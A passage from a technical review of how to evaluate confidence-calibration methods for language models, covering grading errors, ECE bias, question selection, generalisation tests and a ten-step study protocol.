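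Keeping the old answers and measuring confidence under the new prompt avoids this mixture, but it can distort token confidence. When the prompt asked for a guess and a probability, the model's token confidence was 18.7 points higher for answers it had written under that prompt than for answers it had written to the plain question. When the prompt was the plain question, the two sets differed by less than one point. Token confidence in old answers can therefore fall under a new prompt just because the model would have worded them differently under that prompt.

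### Right answers marked wrong

Suppose a model correctly answers, with 99% confidence, that Glasgow Central Station opened in 1879, but the answer key lists 1876. The answer is then recorded as wrong at 99% confidence, and it looks the same in the data as a real confident error.

If a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader rejects a share f of the right answers and accepts a share g of the wrong ones, then

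measured accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g

If a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader marks a fraction f of right answers wrong and a fraction g of wrong answers right, the measured overconfidence gap is too large by a × f − (1 − a) × g. With 90% accuracy and a 5% error rate in both directions, this is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 percentage points. Equal error rates don't cancel out because an accurate model has far more right answers to misgrade. A correction fitted to these grades would make a calibrated model underconfident.

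Meyer and colleagues found grading errors in their own data. They used software to match answers to 100 questions against TriviaQA's accepted forms, then checked every answer marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. Correcting these grades and removing one question with a disputed answer raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet.

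Some of the grading errors were trivial, such as rejecting "Hazell" because the answer key had "James Hazell". In another case the key wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. The researchers didn't check the answers marked right, so their audit could only raise measured accuracy. Any wrong answers the software had accepted would still hide some overconfidence.

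Faulty questions and answer keys are more common on some difficult tests. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for leading models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models were 7 to 10 points more accurate on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points more accurate on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. If a model's confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence gap on those items would shrink by the same amount.

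Some of that increase may come from the checking procedure. The team compared the answer keys with answers from leading models before experts made the final decisions, which could favor keys that models agree with. The repairs also changed some questions, so the models weren't always answering the same questions before and after.

Such errors can spread to later benchmarks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced some of them to older datasets whose answers had been copied without correction. They looked for wrong keys by comparing the answers of 114 models. Stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to match a correct key, even on hard questions, but less likely to match a wrong one. Of the 200 questions that showed this reversal most clearly, 95% had a wrong key according to GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models.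 This check takes little extra work for anyone who already has many models' answers, but it can't find mistakes that the strongest models share with the key.

Wrong answer keys distort results most for accurate models. If a model gets 95% of questions right and 3% of the keys are wrong, about 3 of every 8 answers marked wrong are actually right.

### String match, language model or person

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader must still decide whether each answer agrees with it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic graders with a person who graded 900 answers, 300 from each of three small open models. A second person graded 300 of the same answers. The two people agreed well but not perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

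The researchers gave each language model two grading prompts. The strict prompt counted any claim that the reference answer didn't support as an error. The factual prompt counted only contradictions and false claims. The table shows the accuracy each grader would report for the same answers, calculated from the study's counts:

| Grader | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 55% | 62% | 49% |
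| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 19% | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 53% | 62% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 56% | 64% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 70% | 69% | 72% |

A model that stated 60% confidence on every answer could look severely overconfident or clearly underconfident, depending on the grader. With a strict grading prompt, GPT-5.4 marked nearly every right answer from Mistral-7B wrong, while grading by Llama-3-8B or by word overlap marked many wrong answers correct.

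The strict grading prompt rejected many right answers because they included true details that weren't in the short reference answer. When the researchers removed these details, the share of right answers the prompt rejected fell from 53% to 23%. With a grader like this, a prompt that only shortens answers would raise measured accuracy and appear to reduce overconfidence.

Answer length can also distort AUROC. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence methods using seven graders. The product of an answer's token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer, and some graders based on word overlap also mark long answers down. Long answers therefore tend to get both low confidence and low grades even when they are correct, which inflates AUROC. Answer length alone did about as well as real confidence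 methods under several of these graders but came last when language models graded. Language models also agreed best with human grades on 450 answers. The researchers warn against using one model both to grade answers and to supply confidence, because its mistakes in the two roles could match.

Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 instead. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the formula

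measured AUROC = (1 − 2e) × true AUROC + e

where e is the share of grades reversed at random. With e at 5%, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.86. This is exact when half of the answers are right. The loss is larger for accurate models, and at 90% accuracy the same errors lower AUROC to 0.77, because about a third of the answers marked wrong are then right.

The choice of grader can also favor one confidence method over others. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favorable grader for each method, the probability of an answer's least likely token ranked among the top three methods 50% of the time, up from 12.5%. They recommend averaging the results from several language-model graders, and found that using four roughly halved the random variation.

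Hedged answers are especially hard to grade, which matters when evaluating methods that add hedges. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had an automatic grader judge the same responses ten times and examined those with the most variable verdicts. For hedges and soft refusals, the grader was often inconsistent about whether the model had attempted an answer. Its verdicts also varied for approximate numbers, such as 180 stars per hour when the reference answer was 200, so the researchers added acceptable ranges for numerical answers.

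The safest approach is for people to grade a sample of answers from before and after the intervention without knowing which are which, and to check answers marked right as well as those marked wrong. In a separate test by Meyer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 marked 20 of 100 biographical claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts.

### Why a calibrated model can have an ECE of 10 points

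Even with perfect grades, ECE is usually above zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model gives 100 answers with confidence close to 80%, and a researcher sorts them by confidence into ten groups of ten. A group contains exactly eight right answers only 30% of the time. It often contains seven or nine, and ECE counts both as error. The expected distance between accuracy and confidence in each group is approximately

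0.8 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the chance of being right and n is the number of answers in the group. For p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives 0.10, and the exact figure is 0.097. The expected ECE is therefore about 10 points, although the true calibration error is zero. With all 100 answers in one group, it would be about 3 points.

This bias can hide a real improvement. If the 100 answers had only a 60% chance of being right, their expected ECE at 80% confidence would be 21 points. Lowering confidence to 60% would remove the error, but with the same groups of ten, the expected ECE would still be 12 points.

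The bias can also create an apparent improvement. A method that replaces many confidence levels with a few may leave more answers in each occupied bin, which lowers the measured ECE even if calibration hasn't changed.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that the bias in estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) was worst for perfectly calibrated models. They tested ten image classifiers, each with three possible corrections. Choosing the correction with the lowest ordinary ECE gave the best one for three classifiers, while using a less biased version of ECE gave the best one for seven. That version sorts predictions by confidence into equal-sized groups, using as many groups as possible while accuracy still rises from each group to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes estimating accuracy at each confidence level from one set of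 answers and measuring calibration error on another, so that a poor accuracy estimate can only lower the measured error.

Measuring over more answers also reduces the bias. Kim and Kang used roughly 1,000 answers in most of their tests and found that replacing ordinary ECE with other estimators changed the difference between stated and token confidence by less than 3 points on average.

Meyer and colleagues had only 99 answers per model, divided into ten groups. They report an ECE of 2.9 points for DeepSeek's stated confidence and 4.8 for Sonnet's. A calibrated model that stated 91% on every answer would have an average ECE of about 7 points in this setup, so neither figure is good evidence of miscalibration.

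### What 99 questions can show

Measured accuracy is uncertain when there are few questions. For DeepSeek's 90 right answers out of 99, the standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 99), or 2.9 points, so the usual 95% interval is about 6 points either way. An overconfidence gap of 5 points would be within that range. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way at this accuracy takes about 800 questions.

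The usual 95% interval is also slightly too narrow for small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets every question right, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies certainty. Their paper, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem and here runs from 84% to 95%.

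Results that depend on the number of errors are even less certain. DeepSeek made nine errors, so moving one of them from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower AUROC by 0.11. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, rewording the request for confidence lowered Sonnet's AUROC from 0.959 to as low as 0.909, a drop that could be due to a single answer. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors had unanimous support, but the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 19% to 73%.

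Comparing a method with its baseline on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty. If the answers don't change, neither does accuracy, so the change in the overconfidence gap equals the change in mean confidence. A test with 99 questions can then show clearly that a method lowered confidence by 10 points, but the remaining overconfidence can't be measured precisely because accuracy is still uncertain by about 6 points either way.

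## What must a study show to claim that a method works in general?

A paired test can show that a method lowered a model's confidence on 99 trivia questions. It doesn't show whether the method would help on other trivia questions, on legal questions or with another model. These are separate claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The method worked on these questions | The same questions with and without the method |
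| It works on new questions of the same kind | Questions from the same source that nobody used to develop or tune the method |
| It works on new kinds of question | Several datasets that differ from the tuning data in subject, format and difficulty |
| It works on new models | Models from several developers that played no part in the development |

For the last two claims, a study must also state whether the fitted values generalize or only the procedure for fitting them. Recalibration worked on many models when researchers refitted it to graded answers from each one, but a correction fitted to one model or dataset often failed on another. A procedure that generalizes is enough for someone who can grade 200 answers, but anyone who can't needs the fitted values to generalize too, which is a much stronger claim.

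### Tuning on some questions, testing on others

Inference-time methods have settings, such as the wording of a prompt, a confidence threshold, or the layer and strength of steering. If researchers pick the setting that does best on the test questions, part of the result is luck. Suppose they try twenty rewordings of a prompt with no real effect, and the measured changes in the overconfidence gap are independent, each with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the best of the twenty will appear to reduce the gap by 3.7 points, and this reduction will disappear on new questions. Editing the prompt after reading the model's mistakes on the test has the same effect.

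In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used both a weak and a strong test of whether their method works in general. They trained two models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence before and after solving math problems. Although this is retraining, the same test design would suit an inference-time method. They evaluated each model every 100 training steps and kept the version with the best combined rank for ECE and AUROC on 1,000 problems. They then reported the math results on those same 1,000 problems, which makes the results slightly too good. They also tested the chosen versions on three other sets of questions without choosing again, so those results don't have this problem.

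### How question selection creates overconfidence

Test questions that nobody used for tuning can still be a poor sample of the questions people ask. In a study of human overconfidence, *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 German students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students were 66.7% confident on average and got 52.9% right. The same students also judged which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, for all 300 pairs of 25 large cities drawn at random. On these questions they showed no overconfidence on average, with 70.8% confidence and 71.7% accuracy.

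The researchers argue that people rely on cues that usually work. For example, a city with a team in the top soccer league was larger than a city without one in 91% of pairs. Quiz writers favor questions on which such cues fail, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is). Confidence that suits ordinary questions is therefore too high for the quiz.

The subject of the questions didn't explain the difference. When the researchers picked 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence reappeared. Warning half of the students about overconfidence had no detectable effect on their confidence.

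Selection also affected estimates for whole batches. After every 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had got right. Their estimates were off by about one on the general-knowledge questions and were about nine too low on the city questions. The method of Xu and colleagues, which asks a model how many of ten questions it can answer, might likewise look well calibrated on a test of selected questions and underconfident in ordinary use.

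Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, checked whether difficulty alone could explain such results. They collected 130 sets of results on two-option questions and separated those with randomly drawn questions from the rest. They also compared harder sets from the two groups that had the same accuracy:

| Questions | Sets of results | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
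|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 95 | 64% | +9 points |
| Random | 35 | 72% | +1 point |
| Selected, matched for difficulty | 29 | 65% | +10 points |
| Random, matched for difficulty | 12 | 65% | +5 points |

Difficulty therefore explains part of the overconfidence, but selected questions produced more of it even at the same accuracy.

Some benchmarks for language models use a much stronger form of selection. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tried to remove every question that existing models could answer. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a filter removes those 800, the model is still 80% confident on the other 200. If it repeats its errors, it gets none of them right, and its overconfidence gap is 80 points, although the model hasn't changed.

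All the models tested on Humanity's Last Exam had high calibration error, above 70% for most of them according to Kalai and colleagues. Even without the faulty answer keys described earlier, these figures wouldn't show how overconfident the models are on everyday questions, because the exam was filtered to remove questions that leading models could answer. The filtering affects later models less, since they weren't used in it, but they may share some of the older models' errors.

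A better sample comes from the method's intended use. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reviews the case for drawing test items at random from the environment to which the results should apply. For a customer-service chatbot, that means a random sample of customers' questions. Benchmarks of hard questions are still useful for a method meant for hard questions, as long as the claim is limited to such questions.

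### A flat cut on hard and easy questions

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer and gets 60% of a hard test right. A method that subtracts 30 points from every stated confidence makes the model's confidence match its accuracy. On an easy test where the model gets 95% right, the same method leaves its confidence 35 points too low instead of 5.

Whether the method appears to work then depends on the mix of questions. Subtracting 30 points brings average confidence closer to overall accuracy only if that accuracy is below 75%, halfway between 60% and 90%. With these two kinds of question, that happens when more than 57% of the questions are hard. Researchers could therefore make a failing method appear to work by adding hard questions.

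Real models differ this much between tests. The table shows the overconfidence gap for four of the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, calculated from their results. The LSAT questions are logic problems from the American law school admission test, BoolQ has true-or-false questions, SciQ has science questions, and the SAT questions test reading:

| Model | LSAT | BoolQ | SciQ | SAT |
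|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +50 | +8 | −5 | −14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +26 | +8 | −5 | −16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1 | +14 | −2 | −6 |
| o3 | −15 | −3 | −15 | −22 |

GPT-4o got 36% of the LSAT questions right with 86% confidence, while o3 got 97% right with 82% confidence. Cutting confidence by 30 points would reduce GPT-4o's overconfidence on the LSAT questions but leave its confidence 44 points below its accuracy on the SAT questions. The same cut would make o3's calibration worse on all four tests. Which questions are hard also depends on the model, since the LSAT questions were among the hardest for GPT-4o and among the easiest for o3.

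*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern for twelve models. Every model had a larger gap on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, and the average gap rose from 20 to 42 points. The Claude model was underconfident by 2.5 points on the standard tasks but overconfident by 19.6 points on the hard ones.

Part of this pattern can come from chance. When bad luck lowers measured accuracy, it raises the overconfidence gap by the same amount. Suppose a model states 75% on two tests and would get 75% right on both in the long run. If it happens to get 70% on the first and 80% on the second, the first test looks harder and the model looks overconfident on it. Juslin and colleagues corrected some of their own data for this effect and for errors caused by the ends of the confidence scale. Before the correction, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. Afterward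 it rose by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) concludes from a mathematical analysis that almost all judges will show more overconfidence on harder questions. Finding this pattern in a language model is therefore weak evidence about what causes it.

The life-expectancy questions that Michael and colleagues wrote avoid the problem of luck, because official life tables give the true probabilities and the difficulty of each question. Average confidence was far too high with a margin of one year but too low with a margin of 20 years, where it was 80.5% compared with a true figure of 92.0%. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, overconfidence rose by 7.3 points in the six models without a reasoning mode, but by only 1.7 points in the five reasoning models. It rose by 10.0 points in Claude Haiku 3, whose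 confidence barely changed with difficulty.

Researchers who sort ordinary questions into hard and easy ones should use other models' answers or separate attempts by the same model. If they call a question hard because the model got it wrong on the attempt being scored, they will find overconfidence on hard questions in any model.

### Counting datasets as well as questions

A study with thousands of questions can measure a method's effect very precisely on its own datasets and still leave the effect on another dataset unclear. Suppose a method reduces the overconfidence gap by 12, 8 and 10 points on three datasets and increases it by 2 points on a fourth. The average reduction is 7 points. If each dataset has 1,000 questions and the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error over all 4,000 is about 0.3 points. An error that small makes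 the method seem certain to work, but it doesn't account for how much the effect varies between datasets.

That calculation treats the four datasets as the only ones that matter. To estimate the effect on other datasets, the researcher has to treat each dataset as one observation. The four reductions have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, so

standard error = 6.2 / √4 = 3.1

With four datasets, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the 7-point average, from about −3 to 17 points, so the method may not help at all on a typical new dataset. Adding questions to the same four datasets would hardly narrow the interval. With the same average and spread, six datasets would be enough to exclude zero.

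Even this interval is optimistic if the researchers chose the datasets for convenience, because the calculation assumes the datasets were drawn at random from all those of interest. Testing more models on the same four datasets doesn't solve the problem. Five models and four datasets make twenty combinations, but an unusual dataset can affect all five of its results.

Questions within a dataset can also depend on each other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then tried to prove or refute them. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, and it resolved nine (10.3%). The paper gives a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for the success rate. But one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three, so five of the nine successes came from two ideas. This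 makes the true uncertainty larger than the interval suggests, though not nearly large enough to explain the 51-point gap between estimated and actual success. Researchers should also keep related questions on the same side of the split between tuning and testing, so that the test doesn't contain near copies of questions they have already used.

### New kinds of question

Finlay and colleagues trained their models only on math problems with numerical answers. They then tested them on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and on the factual questions of TriviaQA and SimpleQA. These are the results for the larger model before and after the training:

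| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 75% → 82% | 13.7 → 2.2 | 0.61 → 0.80 |
| GPQA | 54% → 58% | 24.8 → 2.5 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 53% → 57% | 29.8 → 11.1 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 4% → 5% | 88.7 → 39.9 | 0.58 → 0.67 |

The method improved ECE and AUROC on all four tests, which is good evidence that it reduces miscalibration on new kinds of question. But confidence on SimpleQA still differed from accuracy by about 40 points, so the claim that the method makes the model calibrated is not well supported. A study that tested only math would have missed this gap, because the ECE there was 2.2 points.

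Other attempts to carry improvements from one kind of question to another have had mixed results. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) improved calibration on datasets that required similar reasoning, but the gains were inconsistent between factual recall, logic and math. The paper reports this as a negative result and limits its claims to match. *Confidence is Not Universal* found that training a model's stated confidence on tasks that involve finding or copying information worsened both calibration and accuracy on reasoning tasks.

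*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports more encouraging results for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Its correction transferred best between similar tasks, but a version fitted to several kinds of task had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on GAIA, a benchmark unlike most of the fitting data.

A method's ranking of answers can remain useful on a new subject even when its confidence levels are wrong. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate model on math to estimate the answering model's confidence, then tested it on factual questions. Agreement among repeated answers, which needs no training, ranked answers slightly better (an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.726 for the best version of the trained model). But its calibration error (ECE) was 32.2 points, compared with 10.4 for another version of the trained model. Studies of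 transfer should therefore report both AUROC and ECE.

Most of these tests use questions with one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 uncertainty methods on five models and found that all became less reliable when the uncertainty had a source other than missing knowledge. The methods overstated uncertainty when a question allowed varied answers and understated it when the question was ambiguous. A method that works on trivia could therefore fail on the vague requests that are common in ordinary use.

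### New models

Current models differ enough that a method can help one and harm another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated on the clean version of the same test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types. A prompt that makes every model more cautious would probably help GPT-5.6-sol but would make Opus 4.6 more underconfident.

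The placement test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* is a good example of a broader design, with several model families and several kinds of test. Using several families matters because models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so results from a 7-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family are not independent.

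A method that works on one version of a model may not work as well on another. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* applied confidence estimates trained at one stage of a model's training to other stages, and AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89. The estimates transferred less consistently to later versions of a model trained in another way. Companies can change a commercial model without changing its name, so Meyer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model versions and test dates they recorded.

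### Ruling out simpler explanations

A method can beat the unmodified model for reasons that have little to do with the idea behind it. Four comparisons test the most common ones:

| Compare the method with | To find out whether the improvement came from |
|---|---|
| The same confidence on every answer | A better overall level and nothing else |
| Recalibration fitted to the same graded answers | The graded answers |
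| A simple method with the same number of model calls | The extra calls |
| Another method at the same coverage | Answering fewer questions |

The constant should equal the model's accuracy on the tuning questions, since nobody knows its accuracy on the test in advance. In the conjecture study, the model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time or the 0.093 by stating 10%. But its AUROC was 0.714, so its estimates helped show which conjectures were worth trying. A method that only matched the constant's Brier score would have discarded that information.

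Recalibration is often harder to beat than a new method's developers might expect. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compared its method with two simple scaling corrections. For Llama-3.1-8B, the new method had an ECE of 20.0 points on TriviaQA and 50.6 on TruthfulQA, while the better correction had 1.3 and 15.4. But the correction's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.495, no better than chance, so it had only found the right average level of confidence. The new method's AUROC was hardly better, at 0.549. A reader who saw only one of these measures could have mistaken either method for a success.

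It is fair to compare a method with recalibration even if the method is designed to work without graded answers. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such methods still need graded data in practice. Someone has to choose a prompt or a threshold and check that it works. If a team used 200 graded answers for this, it can fit Platt scaling to the same 200.

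When a method calls the model several times, its gains may well come from the extra calls, because asking several times already improves discrimination, as the comparison of SteerConf with plain agreement showed. A study of a method that makes ten calls should therefore compare it with agreement among ten answers. In their survey, Yang and colleagues find it unclear whether any advanced method that works without examples reliably beats a simple score based on token probabilities, which needs only one answer.

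The error rates of methods that abstain are comparable only at equal coverage, when the methods answer the same share of questions. Suppose method A answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, while method B answers 80 and gets 12 wrong. A has the lower error rate, 10% against 15%. But if B also withholds its 20 least confident answers, and 8 of those were wrong, it answers 60 questions and gets only 4 wrong.

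Some methods also need a control that resembles the treatment but lacks its active part. For a prompt, this is a neutral instruction of similar length. For steering, it is a steering vector of the same strength in a random direction, as in the experiment described earlier.

### Checking what else has changed

A method that reduces overconfidence should not make many right answers wrong. To check this, researchers should count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 30 answers go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one point, with a standard error of √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.4. This result doesn't rule out a loss of two points, though a paper might call it "no significant difference". Researchers should decide beforehand how large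 a loss they would accept and then test whether the interval excludes a larger one.

A study also needs to check accuracy on new kinds of question. One comparison method in Finlay and colleagues' study rewards a model during training for right answers and for accurate confidence. It raised the larger model's accuracy on math from 75% to 83% and lowered its ECE on GPQA from 24.8 to 13.0 points. But the model's accuracy on GPQA fell from 54% to 43%. Readers could not have detected this loss from the math and calibration results alone.

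A method should also preserve confidence that was justified. A study can test this on questions where the original model was both confident and calibrated, for example 500 questions with 95% confidence and 96% accuracy. If the method lowers confidence on these questions to 80%, it makes users doubt good answers, even if the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole test is now zero. The damage rate measures the same problem for individual answers.

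Whether a method can affect unrelated abilities depends on where it acts. A correction outside the model changes only the confidence score attached to an answer, so it can't make the model worse at writing code. A system prompt or permanent steering affects every request, so researchers who propose either should test it on tasks such as programming, translation and summarizing, and compare the quality and length of the output and the number of refusals with the unmodified model's. They should also look for hedges where none belong, such as in a poem or code.

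### Deciding in advance what counts as success

A study with several measures, datasets and models gives researchers many chances to find an improvement. If a method has no effect and they run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. They can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the hypothesis, main measure and planned analysis before they collect the results.

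Michael and colleagues preregistered their study and list where they departed from the plan. They changed how they scored the life-expectancy questions, and they ran o3 at a different sampling temperature because the model didn't allow the planned one. They also dropped replies that hedged with words such as "maybe" or gave zero confidence in every option, which the plan hadn't covered. To compare all eleven models on the same questions, they kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 LSAT questions. Because the study was preregistered, readers can see these changes and judge whether they matter. The large LSAT gaps, for example, come from just over a third of the original questions.

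Independent tests matter more because developers publish so little about calibration. In a September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at nine model reports, ranging from GPT-5.5 to open models such as Qwen3 and OLMo 3. All nine contain results from dozens of benchmarks, but none on calibration. They describe their review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report was an exception and compared calibration before and after post-training.

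One proposal is to report a calibration score with every benchmark result. For tasks with a clear right answer, most benchmarks already provide the grades needed to compute it. Without these scores, outsiders have to test each new model themselves to learn whether it still has the problem that a published method solved in an older model.

### A protocol for a convincing study

1. Before testing, publish the exact claim, the confidence signal, the main measure, the smallest improvement worth having, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and the rules for excluding replies.
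2. Draw questions at random from the intended use. Add easy and hard sets, chosen without looking at the tested models' answers.
3. Set aside the test questions, keeping related ones together. Choose all prompts, thresholds, layers and steering strengths on the other questions, then freeze them.
4. Use at least six datasets that differ in subject and format, with about 1,000 questions each where possible. Include some that are unlike the tuning data.
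5. Test current models from at least three developers. Record versions and dates, and state whether the method was refitted to each model.
6. On the same questions, run the unmodified model, a constant confidence, recalibration with the same graded answers, a simple method with the same number of calls, and a neutral version of the treatment. Compare methods that abstain at equal coverage.
7. Have people grade a random sample of answers without knowing which method produced them.
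8. For every model and dataset, report accuracy, the overconfidence gap, ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and the number of missing scores. Calculate the interval for the average effect from the differences between datasets.
9. Check justified confidence on easy questions. If the method acts on every request, check unrelated tasks as well.
10. Release the answers, confidence scores and grades, so that others can repeat the analysis with different measures.
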